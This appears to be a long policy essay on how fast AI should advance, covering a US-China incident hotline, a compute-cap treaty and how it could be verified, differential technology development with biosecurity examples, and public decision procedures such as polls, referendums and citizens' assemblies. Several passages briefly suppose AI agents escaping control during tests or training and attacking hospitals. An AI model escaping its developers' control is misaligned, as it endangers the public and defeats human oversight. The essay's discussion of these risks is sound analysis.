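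On 25 September the White House announced a channel for the US and Chinese governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into Chinese hospitals, China might think the US government had attacked it, and a quick call through the channel could prevent retaliation.

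A hotline helps only if someone answers it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision in 2001. An existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for a cyberattack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on an agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea.

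Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should be involved in any major military decision. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips, including those in data centres abroad. So the two governments can agree on some safeguards while still competing, but they have not agreed to anything that limits how capable AI becomes.

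### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an international treaty to slow AI development. The United States and China would lead a council and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

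The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two to five years to reach the banned level. Someone who hid 100 groups of 16 could reach it in a few weeks if they could link the groups efficiently.

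Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and perhaps exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. These sacrifices are acceptable to anyone who shares their view of the danger, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% would find it very hard to justify a halt that could last decades.

### What inspectors could check

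Neither government would need perfect proof that the other had stopped. The more dangerous both think AI is, the less reliable the inspections have to be. In the stag hunt above, if the risk is 20%, A should stop when it is more than 44% sure that B has stopped. If the risk is 12%, A has to be more than 81% sure.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Frontier training takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. Governments could follow sales records and look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity. Inspectors inside a data centre could then check whether its chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site at first, but hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do some of this work.

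Amodei thinks evaluators inside the companies are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. These evaluators could read internal plans and talk to staff, which would reveal much more than counting chips. But it is hard to imagine the US government letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic with the same access as employees, or China letting American inspectors into its companies on those terms. Each country might accept inspectors from a neutral body, or let foreign inspectors see the chips but not the code.

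Research is much harder to check, because a better way of training models can be stored on a laptop or memorized. The treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. The ban matters more the longer the treaty lasts. If secret research halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a permitted run could produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 took.

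## Can a society slow dangerous research and speed up protective research?

A country that cannot make its rivals slow down can still build better defences without their agreement. It can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom, who named this idea differential technological development in 2002, thought some people would always evade a ban on a profitable technology, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can be worth having even if determined people can get around it.

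*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a guide for funding and regulating research. The paper calls coal power a risk-increasing technology because burning coal warms the climate. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does when it removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust. A defensive technology, such as a sea wall, limits the damage without changing the power station. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk.

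### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose cheap tools for making new pathogens arrive in ten years, and a vaccine platform arrives in fifteen that can respond to almost any new virus within 100 days, the goal of the 100 Days Mission. Suppose also that once the tools exist, there is a 2% chance each year that someone releases an engineered virus, which would kill 20 million people without the platform and 4 million with it. The expected toll is then 400,000 deaths a year in the five years before the platform arrives and 80,000 a year afterwards.

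| | Tools arrive | Platform arrives | Expected deaths over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 2.4 million |
| All research runs five years late | Year 15 | Year 20 | 2.0 million |
| Platform comes five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0.8 million |
| Tools come five years later | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0.4 million |

Slowing everything helps least, because people still spend five years exposed to the tools without the platform. This would do more harm than good if the platform also saved more than 80,000 people a year from natural diseases. Delaying only the tools saves the most lives in this example, but society loses whatever good the tools would have done, and one laboratory abroad could undo the delay. Speeding up the platform saves somewhat fewer lives from engineered viruses, but it needs no foreign cooperation and also helps against natural diseases.

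Sometimes protection cannot come before the danger because both depend on the same technology. Cheap DNA synthesis, for example, makes pathogens easy to build, but a vaccine platform may depend on it too. Researchers can still work on safeguards for the shared technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests developing better ways to screen DNA orders, because comparing them with a list of known pathogens will not catch every dangerous order.

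### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay in November 2023 in reply to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which technologies to accelerate. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential (Unchained).

Buterin's version differs from Bostrom's mainly in its emphasis on decentralization. He distrusts plans that let a small group decide what everyone else may build, so he favours defences that many people can make and use for themselves. His philanthropic fund, Balvi, backed an open-source Covid vaccine that the company PopVax designed with AI. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reported in March 2026 that the vaccine was heading for trials in Australia. Buterin supports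 open-source vaccines because anyone can study them and help manufacture them.

Buterin's optimism relies partly on history. Technology caused smog and the hole in the ozone layer, and later technology helped to fix both. But people had years to respond to those problems, which they would not have if an AI system had already taken control. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reports that he proposed making AI's users and developers legally liable for harm, as well as a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. The pause is a sensible backup, but somebody would have to control it, which is hard to reconcile with decentralization.

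### Is faster science worth the danger?

Before deciding which research to slow and which to speed up, it helps to know whether speeding up all of it would be good or bad. Clancy (2023) tries to calculate this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds both scientific research and work on catastrophic risks.

Clancy imagines stopping science for one year. The pause would delay by a year the start of a dangerous period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. It would also leave later generations about 0.25% poorer and set medical progress back by about seven months. Those losses would begin 74 years later, because discoveries take a long time to become technologies and spread around the world.

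Leaving extinction aside, science is easily worth the risk. A dollar spent on it does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Engineered pandemics would have to kill an extra 0.13% of the population every year, more than ten million people, for the pause to be worthwhile. Clancy compares that threshold with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply an average of about three million deaths a year, while those of the superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, imply about 170,000.

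The risk of extinction can reverse the result. Clancy's more realistic model implies that a year of science is worth about as much as eight to eleven extra days of life for everyone alive, at today's standard of living. The experts' forecasts imply a one in 4,375 chance of extinction in each dangerous year. At that risk, bringing the danger forward by a year is not worth it if humanity's future is worth more than about 95 years like the present one, and most people would say it is. On the superforecasters' estimate of one in 625,000, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 such years for faster science to be a mistake.

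The conclusion depends on whose forecast of extinction is right and on how much the distant future matters. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because the people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that some of them are pessimists in general. That is a fair point, but the forecasts date from before AI models could give much help in a laboratory. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, and concedes that even 6% could decide the matter if enough is at stake.

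The model also shows how favouring protective research could help. Under Clancy's assumptions, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to the total danger. A programme that sped up all science by a year would leave the risk of extinction unchanged if it also made each dangerous year 2% safer. An average year of science reduces ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26%, but a programme aimed at vaccines and outbreak detection could plausibly do much better. Clancy advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous fields such as gain-of-function research.

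### Vaccine models and frontier models

Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies, rather than university scientists, set the pace of AI development. That separation might be useful, because a government could slow work on general AI models while encouraging work on biological ones if different people build them.

Limits on compute would still allow many biological models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, thousands of times fewer than GPT-4. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow a training run of that size without approval. But it would ban one as large as that of Evo 2, a model of genomes that took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, unless governments made an exception for biology. Vaccine researchers also use general models to write code, read papers and plan experiments, so they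 would miss out if those models stopped improving.

Many biological models pose a harder problem because they are dual-use, meaning people can use them to protect or to harm. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. The developers of the underlying models had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Other researchers have since found that further training can restore some of the missing ability, so excluding the data is only a partial safeguard once anyone can download a model.

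Microsoft researchers reported a more encouraging case in October 2025. They had found that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA sellers use to screen orders often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the sellers to improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders had a head start because the people who found the weakness wanted to fix it.

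General models are dual-use too. In a 2025 test of practical virology, OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Such advice would help a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone who wants to misuse biology but lacks the skills. Clancy cites research suggesting that lack of skill, more than lack of materials, has been the main obstacle to biological weapons.

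Treating biological models as the safe kind of AI would therefore be a mistake. Their development is also harder to slow than that of frontier models. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, say that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinated ones lead its development. A handful of companies build frontier models, while university groups around the world build biological ones and often give them away. Epoch AI, a research group, found in early 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

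A workable policy would probably let most biological models advance, restrict the most dangerous training data and screen every DNA order. Screening is useful because it applies when someone tries to physically make a design, whichever model produced it. It has to be good because the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous research does not restrict most computer-based design.

### Who pays for protection?

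A company can sell a drug to the people who need it, but it is harder to find customers for a sensor that might stop a pandemic. Governments and donors therefore provide much of the money for protective research. CEPI funds vaccines against future epidemics, and Balvi funds open-source work. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI under control.

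Investors have started to fund protective technology. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, ran a programme for defensive technology. In late 2025 two biodefence start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, raised $30 million and $15 million, with OpenAI among the backers. The mRNA projects that the US government cancelled in August 2025 were worth about ten times their combined total.

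Cleaning indoor air is one of the more promising things to fund. Intercept Fund's *Ending respiratory infections* argues for filters and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes. Clean air works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, a virus dies out once two-thirds of the population is protected. Air cleaning would need extremely high uptake to eliminate a virus by itself.

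### Can anyone sort research in advance?

In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that helpful and dangerous methods are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He expected any attempt to separate them to break down within a decade.

It can be hard to tell in advance which technologies will protect people. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because both might help to control other dangers. Few people who worry about AI would now put superintelligence on that list. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Buterin avoids military technology because, he told 80,000 Hours, someone might start such work in response to one war and then find it used in a very different one.

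Experts can miss the importance of work in their own field. Sandberg tells how Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

Waiting until the effects are clear creates another problem, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls the dilemma of knowledge and control. Early on, a society could easily change a technology's course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, which makes it harder to change.

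Yet societies have managed to favour safer technologies over harmful ones, though sometimes very late. Industry had burned coal for more than a century when governments began to subsidise solar panels, which were then far too expensive to compete. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, which adds up to an 89% drop over ten doublings. Manufacturers also replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. And cryptographers have developed encryption designed to withstand quantum computers before anyone has built one powerful enough to break older encryption.

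In these cases people agreed on the danger, the new technology acted on it directly, and anyone could measure whether the technology worked. Sandberg thinks sorting dangerous research from protective research is most reliable under these conditions and least reliable for general-purpose technologies. Vaccines and clean air meet the conditions fairly well. Alignment research meets them only partly, because nobody has a good test of whether a very capable model is safe.

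Protective research sometimes speeds up without officials choosing which work to favor. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* examines what happened after the press reported in late 2009 that CT scanners had given some patients too much radiation. Companies patented more ways to reduce the dose and brought more new products to market. But they acted after the accidents had happened, which would be too late for a danger that people might not survive.

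### When safety work makes AI more capable

Even safety research can speed up AI development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models on human feedback, partly to make them do what people want. The same method helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, and revenue from those chatbots funds stronger models.

Safety work can also change how much risk a company takes. Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of disaster, and outside researchers find a technique that halves the risk at every level of capability. The company can then build a stronger model until the risk is back at 5%. *Notes on risk compensation* models this problem. If the company fixes its plans before the outsiders do their research, the research makes survival more likely. If the company can respond to the research, it may choose more capability and cancel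 some of the gain.

Better safety techniques are most likely to speed up the release of stronger models when fear of an accident is holding a company back. This effect was probably small in 2023, when safety concerns seldom delayed a model. It matters more now that OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, since better safety techniques might have let the company release it. That could still be a good outcome if the released model was truly safer. A cap on capability would stop companies from using all of the safety gain to build stronger models, so a minimum share of compute for safety research would work better with such a cap than without one.

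### Who should do the sorting?

Governments can choose badly, and established industries will lobby them to block competing products. Sandberg notes that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. The American government recently stopped funding some dangerous virus research, as differential development would recommend, but it also cancelled vaccine projects that could have protected people from the next pandemic.

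Mistakes do less damage when the aim is to speed research up, because a protective project may need only one funder to recognise its value, whereas stopping a dangerous one requires every laboratory to judge it correctly. If ten laboratories independently consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. If ten funders independently consider a useful vaccine project, and each has only a 30% chance of recognising its value, there is a 97% chance that at least one pays for it.

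That is a good reason to have many independent funders, and to put more effort into protection than into bans when people disagree about which research is dangerous. The argument applies only to projects one funder can afford. A donor can pay for a vaccine's early development, but factories that could supply the whole world within months would need government funding.

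## How can a community decide how fast technology should change?

People disagree about the pace of AI partly because a delay would hurt some of them far more than others. In Bostrom's model, the gravely ill lose the most by waiting, while healthy 20-year-olds lose almost nothing. A translator who expects AI to take over the work may favor a delay because it would bring several more years of wages. Some people, such as a translator with cancer, have reasons to want both speed and delay.

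Better information about the risk would not end disagreement about how fast to go. Suppose everyone agreed that waiting a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. A dying patient might still want to go ahead while a healthy 20-year-old wanted to wait. A community therefore needs some way to combine what its members want.

### Three groups, four answers

Suppose 100 people have to agree on how long to delay a powerful new AI system. Fifteen are gravely ill and want no delay. Forty want a two-year delay for extra safety work. Forty-five are young or worried about their jobs and want a ten-year delay.

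| Rule | Resulting delay |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | 10 years |
| Majority in head-to-head votes | 2 years |
| Average of the preferred delays | 5.3 years |
| Smallest total loss, counting strength of preference | None |

If everyone votes once for their favourite, a ten-year delay wins with 45 votes. In head-to-head votes, a two-year delay beats ten years by 55 to 45 and no delay by 85 to 15, so it wins under majority rule. Averaging everyone's preferred delay gives a length nobody chose, (15 × 0 + 40 × 2 + 45 × 10) / 100 = 5.3 years.

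None of these rules depends on how much each person would lose. Suppose most people lose one point for each year the delay differs from the one they prefer, but a gravely ill person loses ten. The whole group then loses 530 points with no delay, 660 with a two-year delay and 1,820 with a ten-year delay. Launching immediately gives the smallest total loss, even though 85 people oppose it. If an ill person lost only five points a year, a two-year delay would be slightly better than no delay, with a total loss of 510 points instead of 530.

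Nobody knows the true number of points, and people have a reason to exaggerate their own. Averaging is also vulnerable to exaggeration. If the 45 people who want ten years said they wanted 30, the average would rise from 5.3 years to 14.3, but the majority's choice would still be two years. This resistance to exaggeration is a good argument for majority rule, but the same feature makes it insensitive to how much the ill stand to lose.

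Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel about an issue. Each person gets a budget of credits, and each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so one vote takes one credit, two take four in total and three take nine. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to rank spending bills. It reveals which issues matter most to each voter, but everyone gets the same budget, so it can't show that a patient has more to lose than a worker.

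### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls consistently find that many more Americans want AI to slow down than to speed up. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and an AP-NORC Center poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about the current speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a Harris poll that made people choose between speed and care. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what US companies should do.

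| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, too slowly or about right | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Similar | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Similar | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| Axios Harris, published May 2025 | Slowly and right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
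| Quinnipiac University, published September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 64% and 8%. Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast.

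It is harder to say what these people would give up. Someone who answers "too fast" might want progress 10% slower or might want it to stop. The Harris question mentions delayed breakthroughs, but it pairs speed with mistakes, and few people would choose mistakes. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the campaign group Public Citizen cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so that figure may be a little high.

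Support for slowing AI falls when the question includes China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind China. Other drawbacks of slowing down seem to matter less to people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

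Meanwhile, people are using AI more. In an earlier poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said they had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% a year before, and 20% had used them for medical advice. People who use AI can still sincerely want a slowdown, because one person who stops using a chatbot loses its help without affecting the pace of AI.

AI researchers have been much less keen to slow down. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose something slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% something faster. Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but they also have careers in it. Their answers are three years old, and AI has since begun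 to speed up its own development.

A poll can show what people want without showing who should act on it. Fox News summarized its survey of registered voters as showing that they want to go slow on AI but don't know who should guide it.

### Referendums

Voters can decide directly in a referendum, and the result is often binding. On 3 November 2026, American towns and counties voted on 41 measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory.

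Ohio held 21 of these votes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five Ohio communities where limits passed with more than 70% of the vote. The places that voted were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already feel strongly. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area. But opposition in Ohio extends beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

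Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes these results to anger over utility costs and pollution, so they shouldn't be read as votes on the pace of AI. Someone who wants AI to cure cancer as soon as possible could still vote against a noisy data center near a school, and a supporter of a worldwide ban on superintelligence could vote for one because it would lower local taxes.

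Swiss voters set a national pace for one technology in 2005, when 55.7% of them approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. How long it lasted came to depend on Parliament, where politicians found it easier to renew the moratorium than to end it. They kept extending it, and by the end of 2025 it had lasted 20 years.

A yes-or-no ballot also leaves out every option its sponsors did not propose. In the example above, ten years would beat no delay by 45 to 15 if the 40 people in the middle did not vote. If they all voted, they would decide the result, although they wanted neither option.

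### Legislatures and expert agencies

A legislature can find compromises that a referendum cannot, such as delaying a technology for two years, exempting medical uses and paying workers who lose their jobs. But legislation can also stall. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres in 2026, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, says communities around the country then turned to ballot measures instead. The three six-month moratoriums that voters approved in November were all in Maine, and Ruddock reports that the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a statewide pause.

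Elections are a weak way to tell legislators how fast AI should develop, because voters choose a candidate for many reasons. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. A legislator could therefore ignore concerns about AI's speed and lose few votes. A new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants stricter AI rules, sponsored the poll, so he had little reason to publish AI's low ranking unless it was true.

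Companies can also try to influence elections directly. Ruddock describes a network of campaign groups, whose donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, that spent millions on races in 2026 but achieved little.

Expert agencies know more than legislators and can decide case by case. Britain relied on both Parliament and an expert agency to decide on mitochondrial donation, a treatment for women who would otherwise pass on a serious inherited disease. Doctors move the parents' genetic material into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The government commissioned scientific reviews and a public consultation, and in February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow the treatment. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority then waited for more evidence, approved cautious use in December 2016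 and has licensed each case separately. In July 2025 doctors reported that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

This was slow, and some families probably lost the chance to have a healthy child while they waited. But each body made a decision it was competent to make. Members of Parliament judged whether the treatment was acceptable, and specialists judged when it was safe enough to try. An agency working alone would have had no special authority on the moral question, because an expert in cell biology knows no better than anyone else how to weigh a patient's lost years against other people's safety.

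### Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

Most people who answer a poll have spent little time on the question. Denmark developed a way to find out what ordinary people would think if they studied it. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held consensus conferences with panels of about 14 people who had no professional stake in the subject. Each panel spent two weekends learning the basics and choosing what to ask. It then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report that all its members could accept.

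The first conference was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals from a national biotechnology research programme. But parliament was free to ignore the panels, and in 2011 it voted to end the board's public funding.

A small panel can easily miss a group with a lot at stake. If 15% of the population is gravely ill, as in the example, a random panel of 14 has about a 10% chance of including none of them. The real chance is higher, because very sick people are less likely to give up several weekends. A larger panel is less likely to miss them by chance, but very sick people would still be less likely to take part.

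Citizens' assemblies use the same idea with more people, chosen by lot to match the population. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends to discuss what the European Union should do about AI. A few months earlier, about a dozen members of the public in Britain had followed the events around the government's AI safety summit and made recommendations. Neither group had any power over companies or laws.

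Ireland connected a citizens' assembly to a binding decision. The assembly of 99 people recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters agreed by 66% to 34%. A government could do the same for AI, with an assembly working out the options and the public voting on them. The organisers would still have a lot of influence because they choose which experts the members hear. Experts disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe from AI is 1% or 90%, so the choice of experts might determine the outcome.

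### How Amish districts try out devices

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, accept some technologies and reject others. Each district has about 20 to 40 families and its own unwritten rules. Twice a year, members meet to affirm those rules, and leaders look for near-unanimity.

Kevin Kelly, who visited Amish communities for his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, describes how they test a new device. Someone who is keen to try it asks the bishop, who may agree on the condition that the person gives it up if the community decides it does harm. The neighbours then watch how it affects the person's work and family life, sometimes for years.

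Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Around 1910 the church told them to remove the phones, partly because leaders thought telephones encouraged gossip and replaced visits. Later, leaders let several families share a telephone in a small outdoor hut, which let people call a doctor but kept calls from interrupting dinner.

The Amish look for ways to use a device that keep its benefits and avoid its harms, which is often better than accepting or rejecting it outright. Districts also decide separately, so one can learn from another's mistakes. The great majority of Amish children choose to join the church as adults, which suggests that most find the results acceptable, although those who leave after baptism may face shunning.

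But this method controls how a few hundred people use inventions made elsewhere. The Amish go to modern hospitals, but they did not have to decide how fast anyone should develop the medicines they receive there. A trial also has to be safe for the neighbours. A family can take a telephone off the wall, but if an AI system escapes its developer's control during a trial, the developer may not be able to end the trial.

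### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what harm it will do. People usually call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Something similar happened in Harwood, North Dakota, the one town where voters sided with data centres in November. A resident told Rogelberg (2026), in *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*, that residents learned of a 160-acre project about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. Two mayors had already signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital. The company says it holds far more meetings beforehand than the law requires.

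Harwood's measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects. Voters rejected it 325 to 105, more than a year after construction had started. Some may have liked the project, and others may have thought it was too late for a review to matter.

AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes so quickly. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that models can complete would become about 100 times as long in the two years a bill might take to pass. A detailed rule would probably be obsolete by then. A rule that lets an agency adjust the details might survive, but legislators would be approving limits they had never seen.

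Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. For AI, this advice favours small steps between models, limits with a review date, and working alternatives in case a system has to be switched off. It also counts against an irreversible ban, though a pause is usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe.

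The dilemma is a tendency rather than a law. Industry gave up ozone-damaging chemicals late, and biologists warned about mirror life early.

### Whose preferences count?

All these procedures require deciding who may take part, and that decision can change the result. More than a fifth of Americans are under 18 and cannot vote. In the three-group example, adding 11 children who prefer a ten-year delay changes the majority's choice from two years to ten. Nobody knows whether children would choose the longer delay, and a child with leukaemia would have a strong reason to oppose it.

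People who do not exist yet can't answer a poll. Whether they should count depends partly on whether one takes a person-affecting or an impersonal view, but even someone who thinks they count has to guess what they would want. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to imagine they were living in 2060 while they discussed the town's plans. These groups gave more weight to long-term problems than groups that were not asked to do this. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but cannot block their decisions.

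Foreigners are the largest group that national procedures leave out. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but the other 96% may also die in a catastrophe its companies cause, or eventually benefit from a cure they find. Their views may differ a lot from those of Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

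A town has the opposite problem, since it can make a binding decision but controls very little. If 40 towns refuse a data centre, the company can build it in the 41st. Refusals by states would matter more. Ruddock reports that Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause on construction. A pause could make computing power scarcer and more expensive for a while. But it would slow hospital software along with frontier models, and companies could build in other states or abroad. Only agreements between countries could set a pace for the whole world.

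### Should AI companies set the pace?

For now, the companies developing AI mostly decide how fast it advances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and media, objects to leaving this decision to them, even when they say they want to slow down. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

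Karpf's most specific criticism is of the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. They would depend on the company if it paid them well, but if someone else paid them a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, many would end up applying for jobs there. He thinks the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

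Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too, and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He favors pacing partly because it would give the public more time to deliberate. Still, until a government acts, Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access, and voters cannot stop it.

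Few Americans trust the companies with this power. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Whether a company needs public approval depends on what it is deciding. It does not normally need permission to decline to make a product, so OpenAI was entitled to pause its own training. It needs a much better justification for exposing billions of people to a risk of death that they have not accepted. A group of companies that agreed to limit what everyone can buy would also need one. Karpf's objection is therefore a strong reason for governments to control both binding limits and the decision to take extreme risks, but it should not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

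### When a majority blocks what a minority needs

Giving the decision to the public creates a different danger. Most people are healthy at any given time, and they may accept a delay that kills people they will never meet. For example, few families need mitochondrial donation. Congress uses a budget rule to stop the FDA from considering edited embryos, and the rule also blocks this treatment, so a woman at risk of passing on a fatal mitochondrial disease cannot get it in the United States. Hardly any voters would notice if Congress lifted the rule, so politicians gain little by doing it.

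One remedy is to let different groups adopt a technology at different times. In the three-group example, suppose the 15 ill people could use the new system immediately under medical supervision, while everyone else waited two years. The total loss would be 360 points, compared with 530 for the best single date. Drug regulators already do something like this when they let dying patients take a medicine before it is approved.

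This works only if early use puts nobody else at risk. It suits an AI system that reads scans or chooses drugs, but not a frontier model that might escape during training, because that model would endanger everyone before any patient could benefit. The majority may then be justified in making the ill wait, since the ill have no right to impose a large risk of death on everyone else. But the majority could reduce the harm of waiting by paying for more clinical trials and getting existing medical AI into hospitals sooner.
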